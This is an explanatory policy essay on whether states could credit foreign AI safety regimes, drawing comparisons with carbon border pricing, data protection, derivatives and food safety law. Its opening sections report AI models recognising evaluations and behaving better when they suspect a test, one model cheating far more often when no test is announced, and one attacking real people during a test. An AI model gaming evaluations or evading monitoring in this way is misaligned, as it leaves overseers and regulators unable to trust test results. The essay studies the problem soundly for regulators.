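A furnace emits the same amount of CO2 whether or not anyone is measuring it. Recent AI models, however, often detect that they may be in a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and some behave differently when they do.

On 2 December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. A summary by the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The summary adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026),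 the technical report behind the findings, says that some of the changes came faster than AISI had expected.

A model that considers whether it is being tested may still behave as it would elsewhere, so the 96% doesn't show that the results were wrong. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, discusses a figure closer to what a regulator would need. In 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated audits of Mythos 5.2, the company's reviewers found signs inside the model that awareness of a test had affected a concrete choice, compared with 32% for its earlier Opus 5. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

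A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the instructions began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results tentative. peralice also chose the added line because it had seemed the most revealing in earlier work.

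If a state gave credit to models that cheated in fewer than 10% of runs, Fable 5.2 would pass with the added line and fail without it. But the state wants to know how the model behaves in ordinary use, when nobody announces a test. More runs or a more independent tester, the usual remedies for bad measurements, would not help, because the model would recognise the independent tester's test too.

The nearest parallel in environmental regulation is the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, when American regulators revealed that the company had programmed its diesel cars to emit less during official tests. Regulators could respond by fining Volkswagen and testing cars on the road. An AI model may behave differently during tests without anyone having programmed it to, so an honest developer may submit misleading results. A valuable credit could make this worse by giving developers more reason to train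 models until they pass the tests. A model can pass either by behaving better or by getting better at recognising tests.

Test results can still count against a model. AISI investigated an incident in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during a cybersecurity test. The model had often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) found that its justifications were invalid. The paper advises evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model seems to think the situation is simulated. Good behaviour in a test that the model recognises is much weaker evidence of safety. A state could therefore be more confident in refusing credit because of bad foreign test results than in granting it because of good ones.

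The problem also affects comparisons between countries. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months. A regulator could discount one country's results if only that country's models recognised tests, but when awareness changes this quickly, any fixed correction would soon be out of date.

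### Where the comparison with carbon breaks down

Even a reliable measure of AI risk would differ from a tonne of emissions in several ways. Tonnes can be added together, so if one steelworks emits two tonnes less and another emits one tonne more, the atmosphere receives one tonne less. Ziosi and colleagues note that AI risks range from economic damage and physical harm to discrimination and loss of public trust, which may have no common scale. Risk managers in some industries accept an increase in one risk if other risks fall by at least as much. It is unclear whether an AI developer could make up for a higher risk of biological attack with better protection against fraud, or whether one unacceptable risk should be enough to reject the model.

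Risks of the same kind do not simply add up either. Suppose two models can help a terrorist make the same weapon. If one government forces the developer of the first model to remove this ability, the terrorist can use the second, and the danger may hardly change. If another government then forces the second developer to remove it too, the danger falls sharply. The value of one country's AI safety rule can therefore depend on whether others have matching rules, whereas avoiding a tonne of emissions has the same value whatever other countries do.

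A payment would also mean something different in AI safety. A carbon price lets a steelworks keep emitting if it pays, which is acceptable because each tonne does little damage and the total cap still holds. No payment would make it acceptable to release a model that had a substantial chance of killing millions of people. Governments set a maximum for such risks. Under the American aviation rule that Murray and colleagues cite, failures that would prevent a safe landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours, and an airline cannot pay to exceed that rate.

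The emissions from making a tonne of steel have also all occurred by the time it reaches the border, so the amount is fixed. Most of the harm from an AI model comes after its release, and depends on who uses the model, what tools they connect to it and what other people learn about its weaknesses. A safety rating that was accurate at release could be wrong six months later.

Finally, people can use a foreign AI model without importing a shipment that customs could measure. A user in Paris, for example, may send a question to a model running in Texas. The developer can still change or withdraw that model, and the importing state can bargain over access to its market. If the developer instead publishes the model for download, anyone can copy it, and users can remove many of its safeguards. The importing state would then be giving credit for safeguards that some people's copies no longer have.

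AI may also harm a state that hasn't imported it. For example, an attacker abroad can use a model that the state has banned to break into its hospitals. CO2 emitted abroad also does damage everywhere, but CBAM covers only production for the European market, where the EU can collect the charge. In *AI regulation*, Lancieri (2025) expects that governments will have to choose between regulatory arbitrage, where companies exploit differences between national rules, and fragmented regimes. He thinks this may lead countries with similar interests to form clubs, although their differences will make agreement hard.

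### Whether a rough price is better than none

Christoph accepts many of these limits and writes that "compute is not harm", but replies that carbon markets were also crude at first. The EU issued too many allowances and prices crashed, but it later tightened the cap and emissions fell. He adds that banking regulators set capital requirements using risk weights that are open to similar errors and gaming. He thinks an imperfect price is better than none, because without one safety spending remains largely voluntary.

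The carbon precedent is better evidence that a rough price can work than that a rough unit can. The EU carbon price crashed in 2006 because the first verified emissions figures showed that factories needed fewer allowances than governments had issued. The EU could correct the cap because it had measured emissions reasonably well. If a regulator set the risk multipliers for compute permits too low, it might have no later measurement that would reveal the mistake.

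Banking is a closer parallel because its risk weights are also estimates, but their record is mixed. Before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators let banks hold very little capital against highly rated mortgage securities, which turned out to be far riskier than rated. Banks had bought so many of them partly because the risk weights were low.

Christoph's argument supports charging a country's own developers for compute more strongly than it supports crediting foreign regimes. At home, even an inaccurate compute price would raise money for audits and give developers some reason to invest in safeguards, while other rules continued to apply. Christoph sees permits as one layer alongside evaluations and incident reporting. If a state instead accepted a foreign payment in place of its own safety requirements, an error in the price could let in a dangerous model. When the EU credits a steelworks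 with €10 too much, it loses a little revenue and some protection against leakage. A state could keep the harm from its errors similarly small by deducting foreign permit payments only from its own permit charge and holding every model to the same minimum safety requirements, whatever its developer had paid.

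## How foreign AI safety rules could be credited without a price

Governments already credit foreign rules that have no price. In data protection, finance and food safety, officials compare a foreign regime with their own and decide whether to accept it as a substitute. The decisions can take years, and courts or legislatures sometimes overturn them, but nobody has to convert a rule into a monetary value.

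### Data protection, derivatives and food

EU law restricts transfers of personal data to other countries. Under Article 45 of the General Data Protection Regulation, companies can send data freely to a country once the European Commission finds its data protection "adequate". The Commission examines the country's privacy law, the limits on government access to data, the regulator's independence and the remedies open to individuals. It relies mostly on legal texts, official assurances and regulators' records.

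In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice interpreted "adequate" protection as "essentially equivalent" to the protection people have in the EU. A foreign country may use different means, but they must work in practice. The case began with a complaint by the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems about Facebook's data transfers to the United States. The Court struck down Safe Harbour, a scheme in which American companies declared that they followed a set of privacy principles. One fault was that the principles did not bind the US government, whose intelligence agencies could obtain the data.

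A second Schrems judgment in 2020 struck down the replacement, Privacy Shield. The United States had added an ombudsperson to deal with Europeans' complaints, but the Court found that this official could not bind the intelligence agencies. It also found that American surveillance went beyond what was strictly necessary. President Biden then restricted the surveillance and created a review court, and the Commission approved a third arrangement in 2023. The EU's General Court upheld it in September 2025.

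An adequacy decision covers a whole country or a defined part of it, such as the American companies that have joined the current scheme. A country that meets most of the EU's requirements gets no partial credit. After the 2020 judgment, companies could still transfer data under standard contract terms, but they had to check the destination country's law and fill any gaps in protection themselves, for instance by encrypting the data.

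American derivatives regulators compare foreign rules one subject at a time. A European firm that deals in swaps with American clients may have to register with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). Under a policy called substituted compliance, the firm can follow its home country's rules on a subject if the CFTC finds them comparable. For capital rules, the CFTC asks whether the foreign rules have similar aims and achieve comparable outcomes, and whether the foreign regulator can enforce them. Its evidence includes public comments and a detailed comparison of the two sets of rules, often supplied by industry associations.

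In June 2024 the CFTC accepted the EU's capital rules for certain dealers in France and Germany, with conditions. These dealers can follow European rules in place of most of the American ones, but they must send the CFTC financial reports. They must also hold at least $20 million of the highest-quality capital, because European law sets a lower fixed minimum.

Food safety has the most explicit test of results. Under a WTO agreement, an importing country must accept foreign safety measures that differ from its own if the exporting country "objectively demonstrates" that they achieve the importer's chosen level of protection. The exporter must also allow inspections. American officials, for example, review a country's laws, visit its slaughterhouses and laboratories, and re-inspect shipments at the port.

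In 2006 the United States approved China's inspection of poultry processing but not of slaughter. Chinese plants could therefore export cooked chicken to the United States only if the birds came from slaughterhouses there or in another approved country. Congress then blocked funding to carry out the decision. China complained to the WTO and won in 2010, largely because the United States had no risk assessment to justify the block. American officials approved Chinese slaughter inspection in 2019, thirteen years after approving processing inspection.

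AI regulators have no accepted measure of harm like the salmonella counts that food inspectors can use. Data protection has no such measure either, so the Court of Justice asked whether American law gave people comparable rights and whether anyone could enforce them. AI regulators would have to rely largely on the same kind of legal comparison.

### Clauses in American state laws

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier models, which they define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. None of these laws credits foreign rules, but all three can credit federal ones.

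California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. Such incidents include a loss of control that injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

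The state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for these reporting rules. The federal document must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. Its standards must also be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than, those required by this section", according to the enacted text archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The codified version on Counsel Stack, a legal database, has the same wording.

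A developer that wants to use the substitute must declare this to the state. It then counts as complying with California's reporting section "to the extent that the frontier developer meets the standards" of the federal document. If it breaks the federal standard, it violates California law. Federal guidance with no legal force of its own can therefore qualify, because California would enforce it against any developer that had opted in.

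Opting in could also leave a developer with a stricter duty. If the federal deadline were 48 hours, a developer that had opted in and reported after five days would break California law, even though it had met the state's own 15-day deadline. In return, it would have to file only one report.

New York's RAISE Act has a similar clause. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original law in December 2025 and an amended version, which takes effect in January 2027, in March 2026. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), most of the changes align the law with California's. Like California's clause, the one in the current text, published in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, requires "substantially equivalent" or stricter federal standards and covers only incident reports. Unlike California, New York also requires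 developers to send it copies of their federal reports when they file them.

Illinois offers more credit but sets stricter conditions. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a federal rule can replace the whole state law, not only incident reporting. The federal rule must match the state's reporting standards, address catastrophic risk "in ways that are substantially equivalent to this Act", and require independent audits at least as strict as the state's. Neither California nor New York requires such audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

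| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| The federal rule must match the state's on | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | Incident reporting, catastrophic risk and audits |
| State deadline for most incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| State duties it can replace | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | The whole Act |
| Copies of federal reports to the state | Not required | Required | Not required |

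Suppose Congress passed a law that required incident reports within ten days and otherwise matched the states' reporting rules. It would meet California's test, but probably not New York's or Illinois's. If Congress shortened the deadline to 48 hours, the law would meet New York's test too. Illinois would still give it no credit because it would not require audits, and the Illinois clause, read literally, credits a federal rule only if it passes the state's test on every subject.

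Real federal proposals may be harder to classify. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the state laws with the draft Great American AI Act, whose definition of a critical safety incident is broader in some respects and narrower in others. If such a rule covered more kinds of cyberattack but left out deceptive models, state officials would have to decide whether the extra coverage made up for the gap. Two members of Congress have since introduced a bill covering one part of the draft, independent audits and transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. A law limited to those subjects would not qualify as a substitute, since all three states require standards for incident reporting. Congress may also make the question irrelevant by overriding state AI laws, as the White House has urged.

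One Illinois bill went further and would have credited EU rules. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), introduced in February, would have shielded developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, as long as they published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer with a substantially similar protocol could have met these conditions by agreeing to be bound by the safety and security requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act. It could also have qualified by complying with another state's substantially similar framework. The law Illinois enacted recognises only federal rules.

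### What the EU AI Act accepts from abroad

The EU's AI Act recognises foreign testers but not foreign safety law. For some high-risk AI systems, such as those in certain medical devices, an independent body must check the system against the Act's requirements before it goes on sale. *Article 39*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, allows bodies from a country outside the EU to carry out this check if that country has an agreement with the EU. These bodies must meet the same requirements as European ones or "ensure an equivalent level of compliance".

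A Canadian laboratory could therefore test a medical AI system for the European market under such an agreement, but it would use European requirements, so the developer would get no credit for obeying Canadian AI law. The Commission's proposal to recognise foreign accreditation bodies under CBAM is similar, because it would make emissions easier to verify without crediting any more foreign policies. Recital 127, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 39*, links the provision to the EU's WTO commitments on technical barriers to trade.

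Article 39 does not apply to the duties on developers of general-purpose models, which are the closest European counterpart to the American state laws. The Act has no clause that treats compliance with Californian or Korean law as compliance with those duties. However, developers do not have to follow the EU's code of practice. Under Article 55, a developer of a model with systemic risk can instead show the Commission that it complies by "alternative adequate means".

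Presumably, a developer could submit the tests and safety plans it had prepared for another government. The Commission would assess this work, whichever law had required it. Foreign regulation would then help indirectly, much as a foreign emission standard lowers the CBAM charge by reducing measured emissions. But a verifier can measure a steelworks' emissions, whereas the Commission would have to judge whether the developer's safety work was adequate.

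### Certifying whole jurisdictions

In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues (2023) proposed that an international organisation certify whole jurisdictions, without having to examine every company or model. The organisation would set minimum standards for AI oversight and audit whether each government enforced them. Governments would license and inspect their own developers.

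Trade restrictions would make the certificate valuable. Participating states would ban imports of goods that embody AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also stop exporting specialised chips and other AI inputs to those jurisdictions. The proposal draws on civil aviation, shipping and the fight against money laundering, where international bodies already assess how well governments supervise companies.

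This approach would avoid a lot of duplicate work. If 20 countries each assessed the other 19, they would need 380 assessments, while a common organisation would need 20. The approach would also give governments a reason to regulate, even if they had little interest in AI safety.

But certification gives no partial credit, so a country that met nine of ten standards would face the same restrictions as one that met none, unless the organisation introduced intermediate grades. The threat of restrictions is also less credible against the United States and China, where most leading developers are based, because a state that depended on their models or chips would harm itself by excluding either country. And customs officers would struggle to enforce an import ban, since they can't tell whether a foreign factory used an uncertified model to design a part.

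A looser arrangement would let each state decide which foreign regulators to trust. *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) summarises the advice of experts who met while the British government was preparing such a bill. They recommended that Britain rely on credible assurances from foreign authorities where possible but keep the power to prevent harm directly in an emergency. They also suggested a clause limiting this power to companies whose systems could foreseeably do serious harm to Britain. According to the paper, no state can build a system of mutual assurances alone.

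The emergency power matters more for AI than for steel. If the EU gives a Turkish steelworks too much credit, it can correct the rule the following year. If criminals start using a model from a trusted jurisdiction to attack hospitals, the importing state needs to act the same day, even if the foreign regulator is still investigating.

### Two regimes and three tests

Suppose country A licenses AI models. A developer must file a safety plan, have an approved outside laboratory test the model, get the regulator's permission before release, and report serious incidents within 15 days. Country B requires developers to publish a safety plan, follow it, and report serious incidents within 72 hours. It doesn't require a licence or outside testing. A developer from B wants to sell its model in A.

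Regime B resembles New York's law, while regime A is stricter than any in force in the EU or the American states. The difference between them reflects a disagreement among existing frameworks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares nine frameworks for frontier AI, including state bills, the EU's code of practice and voluntary commitments. All nine include a safety framework, some publication of it, risk assessment and risk mitigation. They differ on outside evaluation, which California's legislature added to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed before the final vote.

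A could give credit only if B has the same rules. B doesn't require a licence or testing, so it would get no credit, and the developer would have to go through A's whole procedure, including the parts it has already completed at home. The United States made the same mistake with its original shrimp ban, before it began to accept programmes that were comparable in effectiveness.

A could instead ask whether B achieves the same result. That would let B use different methods, but there is no agreed AI metric for comparing the results. Suppose A's regulator refused two of 40 applications last year, while developers in B withheld three models under their own plans. These numbers don't show whose released models are safer, because nobody knows how many should have been held back.

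The answer would then depend on who has the burden of proof. If B had to prove that its regime was as safe, as an exporter must under the food safety rules, it would probably fail. It would probably pass if A had to prove that B's regime was less safe. Either way, B's developer would get full credit or none.

The remaining option is to compare the regimes duty by duty. Suppose safety plans in both countries must cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but plans in A must also cover large-scale manipulation. CSIS reports a similar difference between American bills, which focus on mass casualties and very large losses, and the EU's rules, which add societal risks.

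| Duty in A | Matching duty in B | Credit | What the developer still has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan covering four risks | Published plan covering three | For three risks | Add manipulation to the plan |
| Outside test before release | None | None | Have an approved laboratory test the model |
| Licence | None | None | Apply and wait for a decision |
| Incident reports within 15 days | Incident reports within 72 hours | Full | Nothing more |

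Only this test, of the three, gives partial credit. As with CBAM's deduction, the developer subtracts the duties it has already met and meets the rest. If the plan and the reporting system cost €3 million and the test and the licence €7 million, the developer avoids up to €3 million of duplicate work. A's regulator doesn't need to know these figures, because it compares what the two laws require rather than what compliance costs.

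Unlike euros, duties are not interchangeable. B's reporting deadline is shorter than A's, but that can't make up for the missing test. A developer from A would also have more to do in B, even though A's regime is stricter overall. It would have to report incidents sooner and, if it had filed its plan confidentially, publish the plan. Each country can therefore credit part of the other's regime without deciding which regime is better.

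The method works less well when one duty depends on another. A's regulator may use the safety plan to decide which tests the laboratory should run. If the plan from B describes the model's safeguards in less detail, the laboratory may test the wrong things. A might therefore compare groups of related duties, as the CFTC does when it assesses a country's capital rules together. Larger groups leave room for different methods, but deciding whether a whole group is equivalent takes more judgement.

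Incident reporting is a good duty to start with because it is probably the easiest to credit. Officials can compare deadlines, definitions and recipients without deciding how dangerous a model is. A study on LawAI's site examined nine areas of AI policy and found strong benefits from international governance in incident monitoring, model evaluations and risk management protocols. It found lower or mixed benefits for bias mitigation and the distribution of chips.

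### Which conditions carry over from CBAM

CBAM credits a foreign carbon price only under certain conditions, and most of them would make sense for AI duties too.

The duty should be binding. Twenty AI companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments in 2024, but a company can abandon a voluntary commitment once a competitor gets ahead. A therefore shouldn't count such a commitment as a foreign rule. The importing state can fix this itself, as California does, by making a standard enforceable against developers that choose to rely on it.

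The foreign government should also enforce the duty. The EU deducts a carbon price only if the producer has effectively paid it, and the AI equivalent would be proof that the developer had done the required work for the model in question. For a testing duty, A could ask for the laboratory's report. For incident reporting, it could ask whether B's regulator checks for unreported incidents and has ever penalised a developer. New York's law allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but these maximums are little evidence of enforcement until somebody has broken the law.

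Proof requires access to documents. California and New York let developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets and security. If A's regulator saw only the redacted plan, it might not be able to tell whether the plan met A's standard. Illinois gives its outside auditors access to unredacted versions, under security rules that the developer can set. A and B would need a similar arrangement between their regulators, or would have to trust the same auditor.

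A should credit a developer only for the foreign duties that bind it, just as the EU subtracts free allowances and rebates when it credits a foreign carbon price. In California, only developers with annual revenue above $500 million have to publish a safety framework. A developer with revenue of $300 million still has to report incidents, but it doesn't have to publish a framework, so A should not credit it with that duty.

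B's rules should apply to models for domestic use as well as for export. Otherwise, B could require strong safeguards only in the version sold to A, and someone in B could use a weaker domestic version to attack targets in A. Models that a company uses only internally are a harder case. California, New York and Illinois require large developers to give the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from such use, usually every three months. If B imposed no similar duty, A would have to decide whether the condition covered internal use.

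CBAM also requires the foreign payment to relate to the emissions in the imported product. In AI, the test would have to cover the version of the model on sale. A developer may change a model several times after a test. Under SB 53, each large developer describes in its own framework how it decides when a change is substantial enough to require a new transparency report. A would therefore need its own rule for when credit for a test expires.

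A government that credits foreign rules would also have to keep its decisions up to date. The RAISE Act that Hochul signed in December 2025 required annual independent audits and prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The March amendments removed both provisions. If a foreign government had decided in January to credit the audits, it would have had to reverse its decision before the law took effect. The three American clauses allow for such changes to federal rules. California and New York must revoke a designation if the federal rule no longer meets the conditions, and Illinois must update its guidance.

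### When states copy the form of a rule

A narrow test can lead states to adopt whatever earns credit, even if it adds little safety. Suppose A credited only licences. B could earn credit by opening a small office that approved every application within two days. Country C might require no licence but send inspectors into developers' offices without warning and order dangerous models off the market. C would get no credit, although its regime might well be safer than B's.

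CBAM deducts only what producers have paid, so they get little credit for a carbon market that charges almost nothing. A licence has no such amount to deduct, so someone in A has to judge whether B's licensing office really checks the models, and may be under diplomatic pressure to say that it does.

LawAI gives an example from arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in a 1967 treaty not to place nuclear weapons in orbit around the Earth. The Soviet Union then developed missiles that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a full circle. The missiles complied with the treaty's wording, even though they could strike from space and avoid American early warning systems. The two countries agreed on a better definition in 1979.

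Audits could become a similar problem in AI. Illinois requires an annual audit of whether a large developer complies with its rules on safety frameworks. Since the developer writes its own framework, it can make the audit easier to pass by promising less. Illinois will credit a federal law only if that law requires comparable audits, but Congress could meet this condition with audits that mostly check whether companies keep modest promises.

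One remedy is to define each duty by its purpose. A could ask whether someone independent of the developer examines each model before release and can stop the release, rather than whether B requires a licence. A licensing office that approved everything without looking would fail this test, and so might C's inspectors if they visited only after release. But this test requires more judgement and gives exporters more to dispute.

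The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, rates each country separately on whether it has the right laws and how well they work. In 2022 it reported that 76% of countries had satisfactorily implemented its recommendations, up from 36% in 2012, but their ratings for effectiveness were much lower. A could likewise refuse to credit B's tests until B's regulator had a record of decisions to examine. It could also retest a sample of the models B had approved, as American inspectors do with imported meat, and withdraw the credit if its laboratory kept finding dangers that B's had missed.
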